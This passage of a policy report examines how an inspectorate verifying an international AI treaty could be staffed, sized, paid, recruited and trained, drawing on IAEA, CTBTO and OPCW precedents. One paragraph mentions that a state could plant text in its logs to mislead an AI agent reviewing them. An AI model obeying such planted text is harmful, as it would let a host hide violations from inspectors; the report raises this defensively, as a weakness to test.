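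CAISSI's mandate already includes working with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. In October, President Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). That could make intelligence staff easier to borrow, though the force has not been assigned to verify a treaty.

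Britain has similar resources. A minister told Parliament in March that AISI works with the national-security community (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Beaumont's time as director shows that GCHQ will lend senior people. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has also spent years with Norwegian partners rehearsing how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead without learning its design, which is a harder version of the secrecy problem in a data center.

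On this view, governments already have the skills their institutes lack, and AISI's hiring supports this. AISI recruited machine-learning specialists because the rest of government lacked them. It had no such reason to recruit customs officers, since Britain already employs thousands.

The argument is strong for customs, imagery, intelligence, forensics and law. It is weaker for building large AI data centers and judging a chip factory's output, because most people with those skills work for private companies. Smaller countries in the institutes' network also have less to borrow. Kenya, for example, cannot draw on anything like America's satellites and weapons laboratories.

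Agencies may be reluctant to lend the people they have. The American export-control bureau's agents are already overloaded, so sending one to inspect data centers would delay smuggling cases. IFP describes several ways for CAISSI to get help, including temporary assignments from outside the federal government and "details", in which another agency lends an employee and keeps paying the salary. It considers these piecemeal measures too small even for a limited version of the center, which would do far less than an inspectorate.

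Security clearance rules can also stop the two groups from sharing information. In Britain, experts who have not lived in the country for long may be unable to share their knowledge in classified meetings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. An AI researcher and an imagery analyst might then study the same suspicious building without being allowed to discuss it.

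Other countries would also struggle to trust borrowed staff. CAISI's mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. China would have little reason to accept CAISI staff as neutral inspectors, and it would suspect an officer on loan from GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, of spying.

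Even a close ally can lose access to models when that access depends on another government's goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that in September the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI, which has no legal power to demand a model, got its access back after 17 days. A treaty would have to give inspectors rights that continue during a dispute, and no national agency can provide such rights.

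How much international standing matters depends on the kind of treaty. If the United States and China inspected each other, as the parties to the INF Treaty did, their treaty would be designed for national inspectors, and borrowed national staff would be acceptable. An agency like the IAEA would find it much harder to use them.

Either kind of inspectorate would need people who had practiced together. Suppose a team finds a server whose serial number does not match the declaration. The hardware engineer wants to open it, but the forensics examiner wants to photograph it and copy its logs first. If the engineer opens it first, the host can later say that the inspectors damaged the server or switched a part. The customs analyst wants to know when the server arrived, and an intelligence officer may have a relevant tip but be forbidden to mention it. Each of them might be following the normal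 practice of their home agency, so the team needs a common procedure before the inspection begins.

Nobody has inspected a data center under a treaty, so no agency can lend people with that experience. Export-control officers have checked warehouses, and nuclear inspectors have worked under managed access, so a mixed team would start with some relevant experience. The United States faced a similar problem after signing the INF Treaty in December 1987. It set up an On-Site Inspection Agency the next month, staffed it largely from the armed forces, and had the teams rehearse at American missile sites before the first inspections in July 1988.

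## Deciding how many inspectors are needed and who employs them

The On-Site Inspection Agency's inspectors worked for the American government. AI inspectors could also work for governments, with the United States and China each sending its own people to the other's data centers. They could instead be permanent employees of a treaty organization, as IAEA inspectors are, or experts on a roster, like the CTBTO's surrogate inspectors. The best arrangement depends mostly on how often inspectors would have to visit.

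### Three ways to employ inspectors

A government that sends its own inspectors chooses them, trains them and can tell them what its intelligence agencies know. It may also need many inspectors to monitor only a few sites. Under the INF Treaty, the United States kept 30 inspectors living beside the Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. At that rate, permanently monitoring 200 data centers would take 6,000 inspectors.

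Mutual inspection also becomes unwieldy as a treaty gains members, and small countries could not afford their share of the visits. Two states need only two sets of visits, one in each direction, but ten states that all inspect one another need 10 × 9 = 90 sets, and 50 states need 2,450.

A standing inspectorate employs one group of people who use the same methods everywhere. Its findings are harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another. But its members have to pay salaries even in years with little to inspect, and a state can still shut it out. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all its field verification in Iran, according to a statement to its governing board (IAEA, 2026).

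A roster of experts costs little between inspections, and its members keep their technical skills current in their ordinary jobs. But their employers have to release them at short notice, and the experts may go years without taking part in an inspection.

### What past treaties chose

The treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used belongs to Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms, each a separate arrangement for checking part of an agreement. Several teams analyzed it at an event in April 2026.

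In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95 percent), according to *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues. Of the 38 mechanisms in agreements among more than two states, the parties did the inspecting under 20 (53 percent), a body created by the treaty under 10 (26 percent), and an existing outside body under 8 (21 percent).

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues say 31, as do Wan, Miars and colleagues in *Trust but Quantify*. None of the teams explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the shares, which are calculated from the number of mechanisms, and the teams agree on that number. Andersson Sundén's team reports that institutions carried out 47.4 percent of multilateral inspections, which matches 18 out of 38.

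Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent here for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectors. The data support this only partly, since states inspected each other under just over half of the multilateral mechanisms. A treaty with ten mechanisms also counts ten times, so a few detailed treaties may account for much of the pattern.

The case for an institution is stronger when someone suspects a violation. Institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections (visits to check a suspected breach) in the database, although they handled only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small sample, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to request a formal challenge when the suspect has a powerful ally. The researchers would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. Inspections would then not depend on a government's willingness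 to request them, but the inspectorate would need enough staff for more visits.

Institutions also relied far more on remote monitoring, which makes sense because sensors are expensive to install but a permanent organization can use them for decades. The CTBTO's network, for example, has 337 facilities worldwide.

Wan and colleagues present the best evidence for mutual inspection. They scored the strictness of each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, and the top three were all between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came next (48.82). The researchers attribute the superpowers' high scores to political symmetry, since both sides had the motive and the means to demand strict checks. The scoring somewhat favors bilateral treaties, because it awards points for clauses about national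 technical means, and only bilateral treaties in the database forbid interfering with those. Even so, the United States and China are in a similar position today and might get stricter rules by inspecting each other than by joining a large organization.

### How the IAEA's inspectorate grew

In 1959, two years after its founding, the IAEA had a safeguards division of five professionals and two secretaries. The division had no inspectors and nothing to inspect, according to a former head of safeguards at the agency (Grumm, in *IAEA safeguards*). Exporters such as the United States were then doing their own checks on the nuclear equipment they had sold abroad, under agreements with the buyers. In the early 1960s the United States began handing that job to the IAEA, and most other exporters soon did the same. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway.

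Many of the buyers disliked the change. David Fischer, a former IAEA official, recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that they might have put up with friendly American inspectors as a condition of getting nuclear technology, but that the idea of unknown foreigners, perhaps from hostile countries, entering their most advanced plants seemed almost outrageous.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 gave the International Atomic Energy Agency much more inspection work, because members without nuclear weapons had to accept checks on all their nuclear material. When Japan and the members of Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear organization, ratified the treaty in 1975 and 1976, the agency could not hire and train inspectors fast enough.

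| Year | Inspectors | All safeguards staff | Checks in the field | Places under safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970 | 40 | 70 | 172 | about 160 |
| 1980 | 120 | 270 | – | 717 |
| 1986 | 190 | about 440 | 2,050 | 899 |
| 2009 | about 250 | – | over 2,000 | over 900 |
| 2023 | about 275 (in 2022) | 848 | 3,136 | 1,367 |

The figures up to 1986 come from Grumm. The 2009 figures come from the IAEA's article on inspector training, and the 2023 figures from its summary of that year. The 2022 inspector count comes from the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022). Borchers gives a higher figure, 350, in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, but the agency's own count is probably more reliable.

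The IAEA made over 3,150 checks at more than 1,380 places in 2024, according to its annual report. Recent totals include visits to confirm that a plant matches its declared design and visits under the Additional Protocol, so they may cover some work not included in the 2009 figure.

An average inspector made about 4 checks a year in 1970, 11 in 1986, and still about 11 in 2023, despite decades of better equipment. The department went from fewer than two staff members per inspector in 1970 to more than three in 2022, partly because it hired analysts after failing to detect Iraq's weapons program. The safeguards budget grew from about $1 million in 1970 to $38 million in 1986. In 2023 it was €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions.

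The IAEA has a standing inspectorate because it inspects known plants year after year. It can plan most of these visits in advance.

The IAEA's workload has still tended to grow faster than its budget. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018 without a matching rise in the budget, according to an IAEA brochure. An AI inspectorate would probably find it harder to keep up, since operators install chips much faster than states build reactors.

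### Why the CTBTO keeps a roster

The CTBTO would conduct inspections much less often. Even if the test-ban treaty were in force, it would inspect only when a state requested it and the organization's Executive Council approved. Years might pass without an inspection, so permanent inspectors would spend most of their time waiting. In 2023 the IAEA's safeguards budget was about €224,000 per staff member, including equipment and travel. At that rate, 170 permanent inspectors would cost about €38 million a year.

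In early 1997, the CTBTO began working out what its inspectors would need to know, according to its *On-Site Inspection Training*. By March 2016 it had trained just over 100 surrogate inspectors and was asking its 183 member states to nominate people for 50 more places (CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*). That round of training ended in 2021, and the roster now has about 170 people, some of them on the organization's own staff. Experts stay on the roster only while they are physically fit and up to date and the government that nominated them still supports their nomination.

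A roster of 170 seems ample for a team of 40, but an inspection can involve up to 17 techniques, according to the CTBTO, and rare skills can still run short. Suppose that each expert knows one technique, that the experts are spread evenly, and that any one of them is free at short notice with a probability of one in three. On average 57 people are free, more than enough for a team. But each technique has only ten experts, and the chance that none of them can come is

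(2/3)^10 ≈ 1.7 percent.

With 17 techniques, the chance that at least one has nobody is

1 − (1 − 0.017)^17 ≈ 26 percent.

The real risk is lower because many experts know several techniques. But the calculation suggests that an AI roster would need extra people in the scarcest specialties, such as hardware security, even if it had plenty of machine-learning engineers.

A 40-person team also needs a lot of support. The CTBTO brought about 150 tonnes of equipment and about 250 people to Namibia for a practice inspection scheduled to run from October 10 to November 20, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The 250 included outside evaluators, whom a real inspection would not need.

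### A sizing example

An AI treaty with declared data centers would create regular work, like the IAEA's. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that members declare 200 sites and that five inspectors spend eight days at each, four times a year:

200 sites × 4 visits × 5 people × 8 days = 32,000 person-days.

If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the treaty needs 32,000 ÷ 100 = 320 inspectors. The IAEA has fewer inspectors than that for over 1,300 places.

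The difference comes from the length of the visits. In 2023 the IAEA's inspectors spent 14,302 days on 3,136 checks, or about 4.6 person-days each, whereas a visit in this example takes 40 person-days. But checking a site with 10,000 chips is slow. In the earlier sampling example, inspectors had to open about 270 servers at half an hour each, which takes 135 hours. Two pairs working in parallel would need more than eight days, and the fifth person would have to handle the logs, the power readings and the network alone.

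A hundred days a year in the field may be too many to expect of each inspector. The IAEA says its inspectors generally travel at most that many days a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin, about 280 of them spent 14,600 days in the field in 2021, an average of 52 each, though that count may leave out travel days. At 52 days each, the AI treaty would need 615 inspectors.

The inspectorate could also shorten most of the visits. Suppose each site gets one full visit and three short ones a year, and on each short visit two people spend three days checking cameras, seals and repair records. Each site then takes 40 + 3 × (2 × 3) = 58 person-days a year instead of 160. If the inspectorate chooses at random which quarter gets the full visit, the host cannot prepare for it.

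| Visits to each site per year | Inspectors needed at 100 field days each | Inspectors needed at 52 field days each |
|---|---|---|
| Four full | 320 | 615 |
| One full, three short | 116 | 223 |

The largest of these numbers is more than five times the smallest, even though all the assumptions behind them are reasonable. The number of sites matters just as much. The threshold of 16 H100 chips in MIRI's draft treaty could bring far more than 200 sites under inspection, though a team could check a very small site in a day.

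Headquarters also needs analysts. If one analyst can review the declarations and records of five sites, the treaty needs 40 analysts for that work. Another 100 might trace chips and look for undeclared sites. With the 320 inspectors, that makes 460 people. If shorter visits reduced the number of inspectors to 116, the 140 analysts would outnumber them, because shorter visits don't reduce the work of finding undeclared sites.

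Even 460 is probably too low, because it leaves out technicians, computer staff, lawyers and managers. In 2022 the IAEA's safeguards department had 870 staff for about 275 inspectors. At the same ratio, 320 AI inspectors would need a total staff of about 1,010. At the IAEA's cost per person, that staff would cost around €230 million a year, without allowing for the higher salaries in AI. The IAEA's regular budget for all its work in 2026 is €442.1 million (IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*).

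A roster could not handle this much work. If 170 people shared the 32,000 person-days, each would spend 188 days a year in the field, which leaves little time for an ordinary job. Even with the shorter visits, each would spend 68 days. A roster makes more sense for suspected undeclared sites, where the inspectorate might suddenly need 20 more people and then not need them again for a year. An organization could therefore employ permanent staff for routine visits and call up outside experts for the rare large inspection.

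If the treaty covered only the United States and China, each could send its own inspectors. Suppose each country has 80 sites and each site receives four full visits a year. Each government would then need 80 × 160 ÷ 100 = 128 inspectors and would have to pay for its own analysts, laboratories and training.

Regional bodies could also take over some of the visits. Euratom already inspects nuclear plants in the European Union, and the IAEA reports that a change in its approach there cut its own inspections by nearly 25 percent. Fischer suggested in 1997 that the agency go further, leaving the less sensitive plants to regional inspectors and checking their work. European inspectors might similarly take on the smaller AI data centers in Europe. This would hardly help with the United States and China, since neither belongs to a regional body that the other would trust.

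### Whether machines would reduce the numbers

The IAEA has already automated some of its inspectors' work. Equipment at many plants sends data to the agency's offices, so nobody has to travel to collect it. At seven Canadian facilities, inspectors may use software to review surveillance pictures, which the IAEA reports saves them substantial time. A floating robot also helps check spent fuel in storage ponds.

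Even so, inspectors' field days rose from 13,612 in 2018 to 14,302 in 2023, while the number of facilities the agency monitored remotely rose from 137 to 165. The amount of nuclear material was also growing, so the equipment may have prevented a larger increase, but these totals are not enough to determine how many visits it saved.

The equipment also creates work. By June 2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 items, which had cost it over €259 million, considerably more than its 2023 budget. From the late 2020s it expects to need more money for replacements than it has usually received.

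A sharp drop in inspections can have little effect on costs. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of the Additional Protocol, which allowed the IAEA to reduce routine inspections at common types of reactors from four a year to one but eventually saved only 5 percent of costs. At first the agency needed more staff, and in Japan and Canada this lasted about five years.

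Suppose that, in the sizing example, cameras, power meters and network taps allow the inspectorate to cut the four full visits to one. That saves 24,000 person-days a year, or the work of 240 inspectors. But the inspectorate then needs 48 technicians to maintain the equipment, if two of them spend three days at each site every quarter. It also needs hardware-security engineers, perhaps 30 as a guess, to check that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

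The rest depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose an analyst works 220 days a year and needs two days to examine each alarm, and that one alarm in twenty leads to a four-day visit by three people.

| Work | Staff with one alarm a month at each site | Staff with one alarm a week at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One full visit a year | 80 | 80 |
| Maintaining the equipment | 48 | 48 |
| Checking it for tampering | 30 | 30 |
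| Examining alarms | 22 | 95 |
| Visits after alarms | 14 | 62 |
| Total | 194 | 315 |

The equipment reduces the staff from 320 to 194 if alarms are monthly, but barely reduces it if they are weekly. Even one alarm a week would be good by current standards. The power-meter software described earlier would raise about three false alarms a day at every site unless it combined a whole day's readings.

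Installing the equipment would require additional staff. If five technicians spend 20 days at each site, the job takes 20,000 person-days, or a year's work for 200 technicians. The inspectorate cannot drop any visits until the equipment works and both sides trust it, so for that year it would need 520 people. A treaty that relied on automation would need its largest field staff at the start, when it would have had the least time to recruit.

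Checks built into chips could save more labor, because a chip that reliably reported what it had run would spare machine-learning engineers much of the work of repeating calculations. Someone would still have to confirm that the chips were genuine and that nobody had stolen their secret keys. The checks would save labor only at declared sites, since a state would not let the chips in a hidden data center report to the inspectorate.

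AI agents would probably save the most time at headquarters. They could compare thousands of job records with power readings, search customs data for odd shipments and write first drafts of reports. The IAEA has started small, with a chatbot for administrative work that runs on the agency's own computers. An agent cannot open a server or negotiate with a host over a locked door, and the host may forbid sending its logs to an outside computer.

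An inspectorate would also have to decide which AI agents to trust. The strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and neither government would want the other's model to judge its records. A state could also plant text in its logs to mislead an agent that reads them. Inspectors would therefore need to know how often an agent misses a violation and how easily someone can fool it. Staff from the AI safety institutes would be well suited to measure this because they already test models for weaknesses of this kind.

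## Recruiting and keeping inspectors

Many of the best candidates for the 320 posts in the sizing example already have well-paid jobs at chip makers, data-center operators and AI companies. The IAEA's vacancy notices are a good starting point for working out what an inspectorate should ask of these candidates and could offer them.

### Defining the posts

The IAEA hires ordinary inspectors at grade P3. They need a bachelor's degree in a subject such as physics, engineering or international relations and five years of relevant experience, preferably nuclear, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). The same inspector audits a plant's records, takes samples, services cameras, checks that a building matches its declared design and helps evaluate whole countries from headquarters.

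Senior inspectors, at grade P5, also plan other people's inspections. In a 2026 notice, the IAEA asks for a master's degree, at least ten years in the nuclear field and extensive experience of inspections, though it may accept a bachelor's degree with two more years of experience. Candidates must be fit enough to carry and set up cumbersome equipment, and may have to work near radioactive material and travel on weekends and holidays.

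AI inspectors would need similar stamina, since an eight-chip server can weigh over 100 kilograms. But an AI inspectorate could hardly use a single job description. Nuclear inspectors all learn how the nuclear industry makes and uses its fuel, whereas an engineer who can spot fresh solder on a circuit board may know nothing about job schedulers. The inspectorate would need to advertise hardware, data-center, forensic and machine-learning posts separately.

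Badly chosen job requirements would exclude good candidates. Some capable data-center technicians and security testers have no degree, so a practical test would be a better filter for those posts than a degree requirement. Because nobody has ten years' experience inspecting AI data centers, the inspectorate could fill its senior posts with people who have led chemical or nuclear inspections and pair them with engineers.

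Some posts could combine two jobs. According to the IAEA's *Instrumentation Engineer(P3)*, one of the agency's equipment engineers may also act as an inspector if its board approves. The people who maintain an AI inspectorate's network taps could also serve on inspection teams, which would save some trips.

### What the jobs pay

The senior post comes with a base salary starting at $103,165 and an allowance for local living costs, called a post adjustment:

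$103,165 + $53,749 = $156,914.

The base salary is tax-free, and the IAEA adds benefits such as a rental subsidy, an education grant and six weeks' leave. A starting P3 would earn about $105,000 with the post adjustment, roughly two-thirds of a P5's salary on the UN pay scale.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for either range. The inspector range looks about right for ordinary inspectors but too low for senior ones.

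Some evidence supports the lower end of the second range. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* cites the salary website Levels.fyi, which put median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The institute is an advocacy group that wants the federal government to hire more AI experts, so the figure helps its case. A few star researchers earn far more than $3 million.

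| Job | Pay per year | Taxable? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspector (P3) | About $105,000 (estimate) | No |
| IAEA senior inspector (P5) | From $157,000 | No |
| AISI technical staff, 2025 | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 (roughly $87,000–$193,000) | Yes |
| US federal staff below executive level, 2025 | At most $195,200 before bonuses | Yes |
| Median software engineer at an AI company | Over $500,000 | Yes |
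| Senior frontier engineer | $500,000–$3 million | Yes |

The gap is smaller after tax. If tax takes 40 percent of $500,000, the engineer keeps $300,000, a little less than twice a senior inspector's pay. At the same rate, an engineer who earns $3 million keeps $1.8 million, more than eleven times the inspector's pay.

AISI's experience suggests that some people will accept a large pay cut. The institute has recruited its technical staff at the salaries in the table, even though the leading AI companies hire from the same labor market. But its staff can live in London and don't have to travel 100 days a year.

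Data-center engineers should be easier to afford. American employers pay them, at a guess, $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which the IAEA's tax-free salaries could often match. Chip-security engineers might earn $150,000 to $400,000, and company shares can make even ordinary staff at a successful chip company hard to hire away. The America First Policy Institute cites a report that over 80 percent of NVIDIA's staff have become millionaires.

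Few of an inspectorate's posts need the most expensive people. Most of the work described earlier consists of counting chips, tracing cables, copying logs and reading meters. Suppose that one inspector in ten, or 32 of the 320, must have run large training jobs. To match a taxable salary of $500,000, the inspectorate would have to raise their tax-free pay from $157,000 to $300,000:

32 × $143,000 ≈ $4.6 million a year.

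That is about 2 percent of the €230 million estimated earlier for the whole organization. Matching $3 million would cost about $53 million, or a fifth of the budget. The inspectorate could probably avoid that expense, because an engineer can recognize a large training run without being one of the few people who know how to make the next model better.

### Finding and choosing candidates

The IAEA received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy from June 2023 to June 2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). That average doesn't show how many applicants were qualified, and the agency still has to seek out specialists in fields where recruitment is hard. At the end of the period, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were empty, a higher number than two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed some hiring.

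Hiring and training an inspector also takes a long time. In April 2025, the IAEA advertised its P3 posts for people who would train from March to August 2026. That is about 16 months from the advertisement to the end of the course, which may be longer than an AI treaty would allow before its first inspections.

The CTBTO fills its roster by asking governments to nominate experts. A government can nominate scientists at its national laboratories who would not look at job advertisements, and it can press their employers to release them. But it can also leave out anyone who might embarrass it, or withdraw its support for a nominee later. Open applications would suit an AI inspectorate's permanent staff better, because their findings may anger their own governments. Nominations would be more acceptable for specialists it calls on only occasionally.

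IAEA candidates may have to complete an exercise and an interview, and the agency may check their references and backgrounds. An AI inspectorate could give hardware candidates a server with one substituted part and forensic candidates a set of logs with a day missing. It should also watch how candidates treat an uncooperative host, since even a skilled engineer could ruin an inspection by losing patience over a locked door.

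The inspectorate could not choose inspectors on skill alone. The IAEA's statute puts competence and integrity first, but also requires the agency to consider members' financial contributions and to recruit from as many countries as possible. In June 2025, 108 of its 180 member states had nationals in regular professional posts. Western Europeans held 33.1 percent of these posts, Eastern Europeans 17.3 percent, Africans 11.5 percent and North Americans 11.0 percent. People from the Far East, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, held 8 percent.

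The agency had 52 too few staff from the Far East and 31 too few from North America, relative to each region's share of the budget. The same imbalance would be a particular problem for an AI inspectorate, because those two regions make most of the world's AI chips and models. Their engineers would be hard to recruit because they have well-paid work at home, but an inspectorate with few Chinese or American staff would struggle to win either government's trust.

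Outreach to poorer countries has had mixed results. People from developing countries submitted 53.8 percent of applications and received 46.3 percent of appointments, but about 90 percent of their applications came from only 44 countries. The pool for AI posts would probably be even narrower, because few countries have large AI data centers where people could gain experience.

The IAEA has met its target for women, who now make up 51.3 percent of its professional staff, partly because women received 148 of the 175 regular appointments in the two years to June 2025. These figures cover the whole agency, so the share among inspectors may differ. An AI inspectorate would recruit from hardware and data-center engineering, where most staff are men, and it might need years to reach the same balance.

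### Seven years and out

The IAEA starts professional staff on three-year contracts and normally limits their stay to seven years. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, this sends people home with expertise their countries can use and brings in fresh knowledge. The OPCW also has a seven-year limit and calls itself a "non-career organisation".

If 320 inspectors each serve exactly seven years, the inspectorate must replace

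320 ÷ 7 ≈ 46 people a year.

Some will leave sooner. If one in ten resigns each year and the rest stay for the full seven years, the number of recruits needed each year rises to about 61. The average inspector would have only about three years' experience. New recruits also need training before they are useful. With a six-month course, an average of about 30 people would be in training at any time.

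The limit is hardest on team leaders. If it takes four years to learn to lead inspections, an inspector can lead them for only three years before leaving.

Many inspectors can also leave at the same time. In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their regular terms, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people, so if seven-year terms had ended at an even rate, about 14 people would have left each year. The pandemic made the loss worse because junior inspectors had fewer chances to gain experience. If an AI inspectorate with the same terms hired 320 people in its first year, it would lose all the remaining members of that group seven years later, unless it gave them contracts of different lengths.

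Retirement can have the same effect. Around 2005, the IAEA expected to lose more than half of its senior inspectors within five years because staff had to retire at 62, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements*.

The OPCW's management has complained about the limit for years. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), its director-general reported that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of technical specialties and affects training, succession and readiness for urgent missions. Managers usually want more freedom over staffing, but the member states have accepted enough of this argument to allow a growing list of exceptions:

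- Language staff are exempt.
- Former inspectors may return for up to three years if no other qualified person is available. They may fill at most 20 percent of inspector posts.
- The director-general may extend the contracts of up to ten staff by a year at a time, for at most three years.
- Since March 2025, up to 20 posts at a time may go to former staff for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away, as the OPCW (2025) decided.

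OPCW members first allowed former inspectors to be rehired in 2014 and have renewed the permission four times, though they still call it an "exceptional and interim measure". The director-general says the returning inspectors have noticeably improved the organization's work. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) says some governments opposed extending rehiring to other staff because it might further disadvantage regions with few people in the organization. Each rehired inspector takes a post that might have gone to someone from a new country.

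The IAEA applies its limit more loosely. In the two years to June 2025, 249 regular professional staff left, or about 11 percent a year, whereas a strict limit would remove at least 14 percent a year. Of the 1,136 staff, 83 were on their final contracts and 277 were due to reach retirement age within seven years. The agency can give some people long-term appointments, and the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012) asked it to be more open about how it chooses who gets them. If the rules are unclear, an inspector who hopes to stay has a reason to avoid upsetting managers or influential governments.

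A short limit on service makes more sense for some AI specialists than for others. A machine-learning engineer who left industry in 2019 would have missed almost everything about how companies now train large models, so terms of three to five years might keep the inspectorate's knowledge current. Team leaders, treaty lawyers and imagery analysts get better with practice, so an inspectorate would gain little by dismissing them after seven years.

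### Competition from auditors

Private auditing will soon compete for some of the people a treaty would need as inspectors. Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). Each has also promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety by then. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

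If the six auditors and six internal teams each need 15 people, which is a guess, the companies will create work for 180 specialists, nearly as many people as AISI's entire staff. American states have also begun to require audits, which should make demand steadier because companies can drop voluntary promises more easily than legal duties.

An auditor can charge its clients enough to pay market salaries, and its staff do not have to move to Vienna or get a foreign government's permission to work. The inspectorate would face the most competition from auditors when hiring machine-learning engineers, security testers and forensic examiners. Model safety audits create much less demand for people who can check chip serial numbers.

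In the longer run, auditing could also prepare people to become inspectors. Someone who has spent three years comparing a company's statements with its records would need less training than a researcher who has only tested models. But inspectors may go easy on a company that could later hire them or their old firm. A waiting period of a year or two between the jobs would reduce this risk but put off some good candidates.

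### Remedies and their cost to independence

Paying scarce specialists more does the least harm to independence if all members fund it through the regular budget, though the largest contributors could still threaten to withhold money after an unwelcome finding. The harder problem is persuading members to pay. IAEA members have generally let its budget rise only with inflation, and the agency lost about 11 percent of its purchasing power between July 2021 and October 2022, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US congressional auditors at GAO. A new organization could set its own pay scale outside the UN system, but engineers on $157,000 may resent a teammate who earns $300,000.

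If the United States sent its own inspectors, it would have to work around federal pay limits. An ordinary employee can earn up to $250,600 with bonuses, and the government can approve more for a few critical posts. Special pay would not make these inspectors less independent, because they would answer to the US government whatever they earned.

Governments can also pay for staff directly. In 2022, member states' contributions covered 35 "cost-free experts" and 24 junior professional officers in the IAEA's safeguards work. The experts, who stay for one to seven years, have skills that the agency lacks or cannot afford. The IAEA does not let governments pay inspectors this way, because inspection is a core job and voluntary money may stop. The rule also prevents a government from paying the person who inspects its rival.

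An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule and use state-funded experts to build instruments or software. But countries that can afford to send people would still gain influence over its methods. Sixteen states had arrangements to fund junior officers at the IAEA in 2025, most of them wealthy. In 2022 the United States was carrying out 105 support tasks for the agency's safeguards program, and China was carrying out three. If an AI inspectorate received help in those proportions, China might well suspect that the inspectorate's monitoring equipment served American interests.

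Engineers seconded from companies would bring the most current knowledge, but would seriously weaken the inspectorate's independence. A seconded engineer may own shares in the employer, expects to return there and might inspect its competitors. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technical experts who would work for the US government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. An inspector's 52 to 100 field days would fit within that limit, but the operator of a Chinese data center could hardly accept an engineer who returned to an American competitor the next month. Requiring people to sell their shares would help, although such rules already discourage AI experts from joining the government. Seconded engineers would be safer as trainers or test designers, with no access to inspection data.

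Fellowships attract people who would not commit to a career. The US Tech Force, which offers 1,000 places for one or two years in federal agencies, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. A training course as long as the IAEA's would take up half of a one-year fellowship, so an inspectorate would do better with terms of at least two years. The IAEA runs a traineeship to help people from developing countries qualify as inspectors. Governments nominate the candidates, but the IAEA (2026) does not promise trainees a job afterward, so the agency still decides whom to hire.

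Return rights would guarantee inspectors a job at home when their terms end. *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization* (Gallucci and Poe, 2015) examines Americans who had come back from the IAEA. Few had much trouble finding work, but more than half of the 20 who answered an online survey spent less than one day a week on safeguards. One former inspector had ended up in an administrative job at a company that made verification equipment. One senior official said most government recruiters gave no credit for time at the IAEA. The sample is small and covers one country, but it suggests that a guaranteed job should also use what the inspector has learned.

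Inspectors with return rights may try to please the employer holding their jobs open, especially if it is a government. A university or an independent laboratory would be a safer place to return to than a ministry or an AI company. A seven-year limit creates a similar problem for inspectors without a guaranteed job, who start looking for one in their last year or two, often among the governments and companies they have been inspecting. Longer contracts for the inspectors who lead teams and sign reports would reduce that pressure.

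## Training specialists to be inspectors

An engineer hired from a chip company may be able to tell a genuine chip from a substitute, but has probably never had to prove it to an owner who disagrees. Suppose this engineer notices fresh solder around one chip in a server during a first inspection. In the old job, the engineer would have pulled the chip out and put it under a microscope.

A trained inspector would first consider what the treaty allows. It might let inspectors photograph a chip but allow only the host's staff to remove it. The inspector would then record exactly what was visible, where and when, before forming a view about the cause. Measurements have to follow the manual and use an instrument that both sides have approved. If the first reading is unclear, the inspector can't keep changing the settings until a result appears. Model evaluators may find this hard to get used to,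 because good elicitation consists largely of trying different settings.

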